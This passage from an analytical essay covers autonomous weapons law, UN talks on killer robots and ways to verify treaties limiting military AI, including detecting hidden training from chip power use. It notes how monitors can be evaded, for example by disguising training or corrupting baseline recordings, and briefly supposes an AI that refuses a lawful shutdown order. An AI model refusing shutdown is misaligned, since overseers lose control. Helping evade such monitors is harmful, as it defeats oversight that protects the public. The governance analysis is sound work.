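Superintelligence could make a rich country less reluctant to sabotage a rival's economy by reducing its own dependence on imports. A state whose robot factories produced everything it used to import would lose little if a rival's industry stopped. But it would first have to replace its foreign sources of metals, energy and chip-making machines, which would take years, and until then it would still depend on the economies that supplied them.

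## Whether such uses can be ethical and lawful

A government that would lose little from a rival's ruin might still decide not to attack because an attack would be illegal or wrong. International law has separate rules for when a state may use force and for how armed forces may fight once a war has begun. The second set, international humanitarian law, binds both sides equally, so a country defending itself lawfully can still commit war crimes.

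### Three legal tests for one attack

Suppose a commander sends 40 autonomous drones into a valley for two hours to destroy any enemy tanks they find. The valley has a village at one end and a road that civilians use. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but existing humanitarian law applies to them, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, so the commander must meet its requirements of distinction, proportionality and precaution. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes these rules, interprets them in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026).

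Distinction means attacking only combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A tank nearly always qualifies, but a civilian lorry that an army borrows to carry troops qualifies only while the army is using it. For this reason, the ICRC wants to limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature.

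Tanks are easier to recognise, but the software can still be wrong. If it mistakes one civilian vehicle in 200 for a tank, and 400 civilian vehicles use the road in those two hours, the commander should expect it to attack two of them. Humanitarian law sets no permitted error rate. The ICRC considers it indiscriminate, and so illegal, to activate a weapon that civilian vehicles can reasonably be expected to trigger.

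Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Destroying a tank beside a block of flats might be proportionate if the tank is about to fire on troops, but excessive if it has broken down. A commander using drones has to judge this before launching them, without knowing which tanks they will find. The ICRC says every possible strike must be lawful. Some states weigh the advantage of an attack as a whole, which would let the commander count the benefit of destroying a whole tank battalion.

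Precaution means taking all feasible steps to spare civilians. The commander could keep the drones away from the village, have an operator ready to recall them, and wait until night. If only ten vehicles used the road at night, the expected number of mistaken attacks would fall from two to 0.05. With such limits, the attack could well be lawful. Armed forces already use most autonomous weapons under similar limits, against missiles, radars and warships in places without civilians.

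Attacks on people are harder to justify, because a soldier can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds. In the ICRC's example, a soldier lays down a weapon and raises his hands, which sensors might confuse with preparing to shoot. A superintelligence might recognise surrender better than any human, but people would still have the duty to judge an attack. Government experts at the UN have considered stating that humanitarian law imposes obligations on states and individuals, "not machines", according to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work*.

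### Who is responsible when a machine kills unlawfully

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in a 2007 article, "Killer Robots", that nobody could fairly be blamed for some of an autonomous weapon's acts. He imagines a weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered. The programmers may have warned that it could make choices they did not intend, and the commander could not predict or control its choice. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow thinks a war can be just only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using such weapons is wrong.

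The main reply is that the commander is responsible for choosing to use the weapon. This works well for foreseeable harm. The commander in the valley who expected two mistaken attacks and launched anyway could not blame the drones. The reply works less well when a machine does something nobody had reason to expect, since war crimes generally require intent or knowledge. The state might owe compensation, but perhaps no individual would be guilty. *Statement on Box V* (2026), by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, argues that meaningful responsibility requires meaningful human control.

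Ordinary weapons can also malfunction and kill civilians without anyone having committed a crime, and governments don't ban all of them for that reason. Sparrow's argument is therefore stronger against unpredictable weapons than against autonomous weapons in general. It would be especially strong against a superintelligence, which might choose methods its operators had never imagined.

### Human dignity

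Another objection, the loss of human dignity, applies even if the machine never makes a mistake. L'Osservatorio lists it among humanitarian agencies' main ethical objections, along with the loss of human agency and the erosion of moral responsibility. The dignity objection is that a person should not die because their shape or movements matched a pattern, without any human having considered whether to spare them.

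Critics reply that lawful weapons often kill this way already, since a gunner who fires at a map coordinate knows nothing about the people there. They add that if autonomous weapons killed eight civilians in a battle where soldiers would have killed ten, banning them for the sake of dignity would mean two more deaths. Supporters of the dignity argument can accept those deaths, or reply that the gunner at least knows he is choosing to kill. Their argument is about killing people, so it supports a ban on machines that hunt soldiers but not on machines that destroy uncrewed radars.

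### Arkin's case for lawful robots

The roboticist Ronald Arkin believes machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is surer of its target. It feels no fear or desire for revenge, and it could report crimes by the soldiers beside it. Arkin designed an "ethical governor", software that checks proposed attacks against legal rules and blocks any that would break them.

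His evidence about soldiers includes a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq, in which only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of Marines agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. About one in ten admitted mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. The US government now makes a similar argument. An American official told the UN this year that human judgment in war is "often flawed" and that AI can make force more precise, according to The Spokesman-Review.

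The survey shows that soldiers behave badly, but not that machines would behave better. A governor can't block an attack on a civilian if the sensors have misclassified the civilian as a fighter. Software can also repeat one error on a scale that soldiers rarely match. Suppose 1,000 soldiers each have a 2 per cent chance of making an unlawful attack, while 1,000 identical drones have a 1 per cent chance of sharing a fault that makes them all do so. The drones would make ten unlawful attacks on average, compared with 20 by the soldiers, but if the fault occurred they would make 1,000.

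Arkin has supported a moratorium until machines meet the standard he describes. Superintelligence could make his case much stronger, because it should be better than people at tasks like recognising civilians. But the comparison would then have to include a human officer working with the same AI, not just a frightened soldier working alone.

### Approving a plan nobody can follow

A superintelligent planner raises a different problem from an autonomous drone, because a person would still approve its plan. People tend to trust advice from machines too readily, but even a careful general might not understand it. The ICRC compares using an autonomous weapon to "blind firing" if the user cannot understand, predict or explain it. Its paper doesn't cover decision-support systems, but a commander who accepts their advice has the same duty to judge each attack.

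An AI might recommend destroying a small bridge because it predicts that the enemy will respond in a way that leads to the enemy's own defeat six moves later. A general can check who uses the bridge and estimate the harm to them. But proportionality also requires weighing that harm against the military advantage, and the ICRC excludes advantages that are speculative or remote. A general who can't follow the six moves would have only the AI's prediction as evidence that the advantage exists. The attack might therefore be unlawful even if the prediction is correct.

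Patients agree to operations they don't understand, so consent doesn't always require understanding. But surgery differs from a military strike planned by a superintelligence, because surgeons have known success rates, other surgeons can check their advice, and patients risk their own lives. A strike on a bridge endangers people nearby who haven't agreed to it.

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control. The system must respond to the moral reasons that matter to people, and its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands what it can do and their own responsibility for it. A well-designed superintelligence could meet the first condition but fail the second.

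A government could restore some control by setting limits in advance, such as forbidding attacks on hospitals or on an enemy's nuclear forces. The AI could then choose any plan within them. The government would have control over what the AI did, though not over its reasons, and the limits would protect only against harms that somebody had thought of.

### Attacking a rival's AI project before it succeeds

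The UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another, except in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs" or with the Security Council's permission. Many governments accept that a state may also act against an attack that is about to happen. The classic statement of when it may do so comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American ship that British forces destroyed in 1837. The need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

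Building a superintelligence is not an armed attack, and most international lawyers would consider it illegal to bomb a data centre just because its owner might become dangerous. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's raid on the Iraqi reactor in 1981. Some lawyers, and at times the US government, favour a looser test, under which a state may act at its last chance to defend itself. Even under that test, the rival would usually have to be committed to attacking, and having a capability doesn't prove an intention to use it. The Security Council would be little help, because the United States and China can both veto its decisions.

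The UN Charter's ban on the threat or use of force is a problem for MAIM, the proposal to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that a threat of force is illegal if carrying it out would be. A government that publicly threatened to bomb a rival's data centres might therefore break the Charter even if it never carried out the threat. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) calls MAIM a prominent example of military AI arms control. But arms control normally means limits that states have accepted, and no state has agreed to let others sabotage its AI.

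Fear that a rival will lose control of its AI gives the saboteur a somewhat better legal argument. Under the plea of necessity, a state may break an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The International Court of Justice said in 1997 that even a distant peril could qualify if it were certain and inevitable, but that mere fear was not enough. Experts disagree too much about loss of control for it to meet that standard today. Necessity also can't justify the use of force.

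### Could a bloodless disarming be just?

A strike that destroyed another country's weapons without killing anyone would still be a use of force, so it would normally be illegal. Its morality is less clear, because the usual objection to war is that it kills people.

If, for illustration, the chance of a nuclear war that would kill 100 million people were one in 1,000 each year, the expected toll over 50 years would be about 4.9 million. A disarming strike with a 2 per cent chance of failing, and 50 million deaths if it failed, would have an expected toll of one million, so it looks better if only deaths are counted. With a 10 per cent chance of failure, the two options would be about equal. No leader could test a plan well enough to know which failure rate was right.

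The philosopher Michael Walzer would reject the strike for another reason. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he allows a state to attack first only if its enemy has shown that it intends harm, is actively preparing, and would become much more dangerous if the state waited. A country that keeps nuclear weapons only to deter others doesn't meet those conditions.

The calculation also leaves out the disarmed country's dependence on the winner's goodwill after the strike. Anyone who values freedom from domination would count that dependence as a serious wrong, even if the winner behaved well. The winner could make its motives more believable by offering to give up its own nuclear weapons, but the superintelligence that had disarmed one rival could still overpower others.

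### When economic sabotage breaks the law

Spying on a rival's AI project is usually a crime under the rival's own laws, but international law doesn't generally forbid it. Sabotage can break several international rules, depending on its effects.

| Rule | What it forbids | Where states disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | Interfering with systems or government functions on another state's territory | France treats this as a binding rule for cyber operations, and Britain does not |
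| Non-intervention | Coercing a state over matters it may decide for itself | Whether severe disruption is coercion if the attacker demands nothing |
| Ban on force | Operations with effects comparable to those of military force | Whether purely economic damage can be enough |
| Humanitarian law, during war | Attacks on civilians and civilian objects | Whether disabling a computer without physical damage is an "attack" |

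A state may choose its own economic system, but pressure alone isn't always coercion. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had unlawfully intervened in Nicaragua by supporting rebels. It did not find that the American trade embargo was also unlawful intervention, although the embargo did violate a treaty between the two countries. Refusing to sell AI chips is therefore usually lawful unless a trade agreement forbids it.

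Secretly lowering the output of a chip factory is harder to classify. If coercion means forcing a government to make a choice, a government that doesn't know about the attack isn't being coerced. Britain's attorney general argued in 2022 for a broader view, under which disrupting energy supplies or the financial system could be unlawful intervention. Even on the narrower view, the tampering might violate sovereignty. International law allows countermeasures, which are otherwise illegal responses to another state's illegal act, but the saboteur couldn't use that defense because developing AI is not illegal.

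A cyber operation that blew up power stations would almost certainly be a use of force. The Dutch government said in 2019 that it could not rule out that an operation with a very serious financial or economic impact would also qualify. To respond with military force, a state generally has to show that it has suffered an armed attack, a term the International Court of Justice reserves for the gravest uses of force. The United States says any unlawful use of force is enough. An attack like the one on French refrigerators would probably fall well below the court's standard, despite the fires it caused.

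The wartime ban on targeting civilian objects applies mainly to attacks, and states disagree about which cyber operations count as attacks. Israel's published view is that a cyber operation counts only if it is expected to cause physical damage. France also counts operations that stop equipment working, even temporarily. Under the Israeli view, an army could erase an enemy bank's records without making an attack, although other rules might still protect the bank. The United States claims a right to attack economic targets that sustain an enemy's war effort, such as oil exports. The ICRC and many governments reject this claim.

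If the operation is an attack, its planners also have to count indirect harm. The ICRC sets no limit of time or distance on this harm, provided it is reasonably foreseeable, so deaths in hospitals after a blackout would count. A superintelligence might foresee harm that human planners would miss, which would give its owner less excuse for causing it.

### Forces that cannot refuse

A ruler who wants to fire on demonstrators needs soldiers who will do it. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow could not get an elite unit to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters, but other commanders obeyed and their soldiers killed hundreds of people, possibly more. Refusal is an unreliable check, but automated forces could remove it, because a ruler might need only a few loyal operators instead of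 thousands of soldiers.

The ICRC warns in a *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that countries which develop autonomous weapons to attack people may also use them in law enforcement. Human rights law is much stricter than the law of war and permits force only as a last resort, when absolutely necessary. Police officers who can face trial later have a reason to obey that law even if a dictator ignores it.

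Arkin's arguments partly apply here too, because a machine could refuse an unlawful order more reliably than a frightened conscript, and keep a record for the courts. But someone would have to decide which orders were unlawful, and a ruler could try to replace that person. A system able to refuse its government's orders could also refuse a lawful order to shut down. A legislature could reduce both dangers by requiring several independent officials to approve any use of automated force inside the country.

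Using fewer soldiers also makes it easier for leaders to start wars abroad. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that it could continue bombing Libya past a 60-day legal limit without approval from Congress, partly because American forces faced little risk of casualties. Drones reduce that risk further, which saves soldiers' lives but also removes a reason for voters to ask whether a war is worth fighting.

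### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. The Japan Times (2021) reported that a review conference in 2021 ended without progress after Japan, the United States and other countries opposed steps towards binding rules.

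UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called lethal autonomous weapons politically unacceptable and morally repugnant since 2018. In 2023 he urged states to conclude a binding agreement by 2026 to ban those that work without human control or can't comply with humanitarian law, as the Austrian site news.at recounts in *UN-Konferenz in Genf entscheidet bis Freitag, wie es bei Killerrobotern weitergeht*. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to begin negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). By August 2026 the number was over 70, including 66 parties to the CCW, the campaign reports.

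#### The September text

On 4 September 2026 a group of government experts adopted its final report by consensus, according to a United Nations transcript. The report contains elements of a possible agreement but doesn't say whether they should be binding. According to the ICRC, the July draft would ban weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit. It would also require human judgment and control, realistic testing, and predictable and explainable behaviour.

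The group defines a weapon by what it can do, not by what its designers intended, so a drone with an autonomous mode would count even if its makers expected pilots to fly it. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair also explained an exception for specific groups of targets that people have chosen themselves. That exception might cover drones sent against one particular column that the commander had identified, but the drones hunting any tank in the valley would still fall under the definition.

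The ICRC considers the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations but wants to strengthen it. The draft lacked a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and the experts had removed an earlier provision limiting targets to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC fears that without such additions, the text may merely repeat existing law. The experts' *Rolling Text* (2025), for example, prohibits using autonomous weapons to attack civilians, which is already illegal with any weapon.

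The consensus also hid disagreement. Turkey said that it accepted the text only as a technical reference, that "control" did not mean constant direct human control, and that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty.

#### The November review conference

Before the conference began in Geneva on 16 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on autonomous weapons. Human rights groups wanted states to finish a new protocol within a year, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Early on 21 November, the parties agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, as the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports.

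Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that about 100 countries had supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russia and the United States maintain that existing law is sufficient, and American officials had warned earlier in the year against a standard that "stigmatizes innovation". The agreement leaves open whether any new rules will be binding. Russia's procedural objections forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, and diplomats spent much of the final night arguing over a few words.

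China's position is less clear. In 2018 it said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. In a 2022 paper for the expert group, it described "unacceptable" weapons as lethal, free of human intervention throughout their operation, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Few armies would want a weapon with all five traits. The list fits a military superintelligence that has escaped control much better than it fits the drones that China and its rivals are building.

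Even a binding CCW protocol would not prohibit a ruler from using drones against demonstrators, because the convention doesn't cover riots and similar unrest inside a country. Human rights law would still apply in those cases.

Some observers and former officers told Reuters that states should consider negotiating outside the CCW, so that no single country could block them. Governments did this with anti-personnel landmines in 1997. Most countries joined that treaty, but the United States, China and Russia never did, and by early 2026 five European countries near Russia had left it. The ICRC prefers to cite the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which states agreed to before armies had widely used the weapons. But those lasers offered little military advantage, while drones already cause most Russian casualties in Ukraine. A treaty outside the CCW would probably not include the states most likely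 to build superintelligence, but it could bind many of the countries that buy their weapons.

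## Whether limits on military superintelligence could be verified

Even if the United States and China agreed to limit military superintelligence, each would want evidence that the other was keeping its word. The dialogue they announced in September sets no limits, so inspectors have nothing to check yet. What they could check in future would depend on which of four things an agreement limited:

- training a powerful model
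- running a finished model for military work
- the software inside weapons
- particular uses of force, such as attacks that no person has approved.

Training usually takes thousands of chips running for months, so it is hard to hide. The other three can leave inspectors very little to see.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspectors' job into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that a state's declared computing is what the state claims, and that the state has no large undeclared computing. A state that cheats will exploit whichever check is weaker, so good monitoring of known data centres is worth little if the state can hide others.

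### How much hardware a training run needs

Suppose a treaty bans training runs of 5 × 10²⁶ operations or more, and each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. That is about 40 per cent of the top speed of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. The length of a run is then:

time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip)

The run takes roughly four years with 10,000 chips and under five months with 100,000. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the smaller site uses about 15 megawatts (MW) and the larger about 150 MW, enough to power more than 100,000 American homes. Anyone cheating therefore has to either build a large site that is easy to see or run a smaller one for years, which gives inspectors time to find it.

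This choice depends heavily on where the treaty sets its limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them set strict limits on training, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The table shows how long a run of each size would take.

| Chips | Power | 10²⁴ operations | 5 × 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
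| 100 | 0.15 MW | 9.5 months | 400 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | 1.5 MW | 29 days | 40 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 15 MW | 3 days | 4 years | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 150 MW | 7 hours | under 5 months | 9.5 months |

Under the strictest limit, a site with only 100 chips could break the treaty in less than ten months. Even a generous limit becomes harder to enforce over time, because chips get faster and researchers find methods that need less computing. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, after five years a 1,000-chip site could train in about 15 months what would take it 40 years today. The limit would have to fall, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites.

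### Finding hidden data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 MW. Such sites need cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a small building. They cite a test by Joshua Clymer, whose software detected every data centre above 10 MW in a sample of satellite images and missed every smaller one. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre container. The 10 MW figure comes from a single analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

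Electricity records can also help inspectors find data centres, which use nearly as much power at night as during the day. But so do cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills, so inspectors could use the records only to decide where to look. They would need electricity companies to cooperate, which a cheating government could prevent.

All these methods work less well against a state that is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the larger ones would be hard to conceal.

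A chip register would record each chip when it leaves the factory and track it to a monitored site. This is possible because so few companies are involved in making the chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the special memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits.

A register is less useful for chips that companies have already sold. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of the rest, but that about a million might remain unaccounted for, enough for ten hidden sites of 100,000 chips each. Investigators can also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. The data centres that Epoch AI has located hold only about 15 per cent of the total.

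### Checking a known data centre

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they have to work out what its chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that many of the ideal technical methods don't exist yet, but that physical inspection can often take their place.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors could check randomly chosen chips or racks, rather than every chip, for signs of tampering with the monitoring equipment. If someone had tampered with 1 per cent of the equipment, checking 300 chips would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one case. Koopmanschap and Barten propose that if inspectors still had doubts, the operator should switch the chips off and inspectors should make sure they stay off.

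A data centre's power use can reveal that a model is being trained there, without exposing the model or its data. During training, thousands of chips calculate together, pause to exchange results and start again about once a second, so the whole centre's power use rises and falls with them. When people use a finished model, their requests arrive at irregular times and produce no such rhythm.

Researchers have tested this idea on individual chips. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the power use of one chip 930 times, for five seconds each, while it ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their software distinguished training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy. They then disguised training in four ways, and an improved detector still caught at least 99 per cent of it in three of them. *Detecting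 Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses sensors already built into the chips. This is cheaper, but inspectors would have to trust readings from the operator's own hardware.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded a chip's supply current while it did only the work its operator had declared, then had software raise an alarm whenever the chip did anything else. The software caught all 188 periods of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, separate monitors on 100,000 chips would raise more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine the monitors' readings or monitor only a sample of chips. The method also depends on an honest first recording. If the operator corrupts that recording, the monitor can miss hidden training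 without any sign of a fault.

A meter on the power supply of the whole data centre would be easier to install. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, found that such a meter could detect at least 96 per cent of training runs that were not disguised. Against the strongest disguise they tried, it caught at least 87 per cent over a day. In small-scale training, that disguise required 93 to 267 per cent more computing to get the same result. If the same were true of a frontier model, the run that takes 100,000 chips under five months would take 9 to 17 months when disguised.

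These results come from simulated data centres, and other machines with a similar rhythm can cause false alarms. Kimpson and colleagues set their detector to raise a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of days. At that rate, monitoring 1,000 data centres would produce about one false alarm a day.

Other methods are at an earlier stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a device that would record a cluster's network traffic so that inspectors could compare it with the declared work. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a procedure for checking a signed record of a training run. Inspectors would confirm that an approved program had produced the record, calculate a short digital fingerprint of the finished model and look for it in the record. A match would show that the model came from that run, but the operator could still have trained others.

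Inspectors could also repeat a small part of a declared training run and compare the results. Baker and colleagues say researchers still need tests that can detect data and code designed to fool such a check. They expect that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI, but that a determined state will probably be able to evade the technical methods until there is much more research. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could begin sooner, although nobody knows how well they would work.

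### Running a finished model for military work

A finished model is much easier to hide than the training that produced it. The chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly, which makes the work hard to move. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) notes that operators can copy a finished model and run it in several places. If each copy needs eight chips, a hundred copies would use 800 chips and about 1.2 MW, well below the level at which satellite detection is reliable. Those copies could still help an army plan a campaign.

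Running a finished model also involves fewer people than training one, so there are fewer who might report it. If 500 people work on a secret training run and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is over 99 per cent. If only 20 people run the finished model, the chance is 18 per cent.

A weapons programme that used a million copies of a finished model for automated research, at eight chips each, would need eight million chips and 12,000 MW of power. Inspectors would therefore be more likely to notice this programme than a few copies giving strategic advice, even if both used the same superintelligence.

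Inspectors would find it harder to establish what the model was being used for. The same model might plan deliveries to both hospitals and artillery units, with no visible difference in the chips. Inspectors would have to read the questions and answers to tell the two uses apart, and no army would willingly show those to a rival. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could instead limit frontier models specialised for military use, for example by restricting the use of weapons data in their training. But they accept that a small model may often be good enough for a narrow military task.

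They also raise the possibility of encrypting a model so that it runs only on monitored chips. That might let inspectors check even small uses, but a single theft or secret transfer of an unprotected copy would make the protection useless.

Training and use are also becoming harder to tell apart. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that models can now become more capable after their main training, through further adaptation or by using more computing power on each answer. A treaty that limited only the main training run could miss these gains.

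### The software inside weapons

Inspectors can count drones and measure their range, but they can't see whether the software makes a drone wait for a person's approval. If a drone can already find a vehicle, follow it and steer into it, an army can make it autonomous with a software update that removes that requirement, and could send the update to 10,000 drones overnight.

An inspector could record a digital fingerprint of a drone's approved software and check on a later visit that the software still matched it. This would not show what the drone had run between visits, or whether the army had another version ready for wartime. A separate electronic lock that blocked attacks until it received an operator's code would be harder to alter quickly. But a computer could be set to send the code automatically, so the code's arrival would not prove that a person had approved the attack.

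*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) finds two ideas of control in the American policy on autonomous weapons. One is control "by design", which mainly requires a weapon to be reliable and predictable. The other is a "finger on the button", which requires a weapon to finish its attack within the time its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request more instructions. Inspectors could test a sample weapon against either requirement, but the test would cover only the software installed that day.

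The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its member states to review whether new weapons are lawful, but they carry out the reviews themselves and don't have to publish the results. The UN expert group's proposed definition of autonomous weapons would cover a drone with a hidden autonomous mode, but it is less clear how it would apply to a drone that needed new software before it could operate autonomously.

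### Records of attacks

A limit on particular uses of force would have to rely mostly on evidence collected afterwards. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armed forces keep secure records of attacks by remotely operated weapons. A record could include what the operator saw, when the operator approved the attack and what the weapon then did. The armed forces would keep the record secret but give the record's digital fingerprint to an international body. In a dispute, investigators could ask for the record and use the fingerprint to check that nobody had altered it.

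This would make it difficult to invent an approval after a massacre, but an army could leave an attack out of its records. Investigators could look for unrecorded attacks by comparing the records with craters, wreckage and witness statements. They would need access to the battlefield, and the other side might have moved or destroyed evidence.

Even a complete record might not settle whether a person had meaningful control over an attack. It could show that an officer pressed a button after 20 seconds, but not whether the officer had thought about the target. It would be better evidence of compliance with a rule that someone must approve every attack than with a vaguer requirement of meaningful human control.

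### What nuclear and chemical inspectors can measure

Nuclear inspectors have an advantage because nuclear weapons need uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can weigh, seal and measure. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) bases its deadlines for detecting missing material on how quickly a state could use it in a bomb. It aims to detect missing plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month if the material is nearly ready for use, and missing natural uranium within about a year.

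Physical measurement also helped enforce the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. Fujimoto and Benz describe two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, although the treaty banned only one. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable instrument can yet measure whether an AI model would be dangerous.

The Soviet Union refused such inspections for years, so the first agreements to limit nuclear missiles, in the early 1970s, relied on satellites and other intelligence. Before 1991, the IAEA visited the sites Iraq had declared but missed its secret nuclear work. The agency gained wider powers afterwards. An AI inspectorate that saw only declared data centres would have the same weakness.

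Chemical weapons inspection is a closer parallel to verifying limits on AI, because many ordinary factories handle chemicals that could also go into weapons. Inspectors visit these plants, take samples and follow procedures designed to protect trade secrets. They also supervised the destruction of declared chemical weapons, which ended when the United States finished destroying its stock in 2023. But a country can hide part of its stock. Syria handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals after joining the treaty in 2013, and international investigators later held its government responsible for a sarin attack in 2017.

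Investigators could identify that attack because sarin leaves traces in soil and in victims' bodies, but a missile leaves the same crater whether an AI or a person chose it. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) adds that efforts to control AI have concentrated on hardware because software spreads easily and can evade monitoring.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is fairly optimistic about verifying agreements on AI training that uses thousands of chips. He thinks the difficulties could become no worse than those nuclear inspectors managed, if governments prepare. They would need affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets, and an early inspection system they could expand quickly once they were willing to do more.

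Good verification can't keep a treaty in force by itself. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads and allowed inspections, expired in February 2026.

### The "dead zone" and the AI cartel

In Kreps and colleagues' collection, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are more pessimistic. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where military and civilian versions of a technology are almost identical and both are in use throughout the economy and the armed forces. To tell the two versions apart, inspectors would have to look so closely that they would learn commercial secrets and military weaknesses. States would therefore rather compete than let inspectors in.

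Vaynman and Volpe reject proposals for an "IAEA for AI" that would inspect general-purpose models, because an inspector who examined a leading model might learn how it worked, what data its developers had used and how the armed forces planned to use it. By contrast, inspecting a nuclear power station reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

AI could push other weapons into the dead zone too. Soldiers turned commercial drones into weapons during the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, and Vaynman and Volpe think AI could shorten such conversions from months to hours. They also imagine a civilian cargo ship that can sail without a crew. If a navy added missile launchers, the ship might look no different from the outside.

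Vaynman and Volpe disagree with Baker mainly about whether inspectors can check a system without learning its secrets. The power measurements support Baker on training, since they can detect a forbidden run without revealing the model. They help much less with limits on military use, because they can't show whether a model is being used for military or commercial planning. The dead zone is therefore a stronger objection to limits on what AI does than to limits on how much computing a state uses to train it.

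Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel", in which leading states and companies would agree to keep military AI visibly different from civilian AI. Members might put digital watermarks in military systems, run those systems on special chips or separate networks, and design them to explain their decisions in ways people can follow. Auditors would check that these features were present. Members would sell advanced military AI only to countries that accepted the rules, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group sets conditions for selling nuclear technology.

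They give the example of long-range missiles and space rockets, which the United States and the Soviet Union deployed in similar ways in the 1960s. The armed forces later put their missiles in underground silos so that they would survive an attack, while space agencies kept launching from above ground to carry heavier loads. This made the two easy to tell apart, although neither decision was about arms control.

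Companies might join the cartel to win government contracts, avoid exclusion from large markets or get help with the cost of following the rules. Vaynman and Volpe don't think one country could impose such rules alone, because AI is too widespread. They also think an agreement between the United States and China would be too narrow, because other countries and private companies matter.

A watermark identifies only systems whose owners want them identified. A government that secretly used a civilian model for war would leave the watermark out, and inspectors would see an ordinary civilian model. Vaynman and Volpe answer that early rules make later cheating harder, as Iran found when it tried to hide nuclear work after accepting inspections. But inspectors can detect uranium even when a government lies about it, whereas they couldn't detect that a watermark had been left out.

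The cartel also depends on its members being roughly equal. Vaynman and Volpe assume that no major power will be far ahead of the others for long. A state that expected to be the only owner of superintelligence would have less reason to make its weapons easy to recognise.

### Breakout time and detection time

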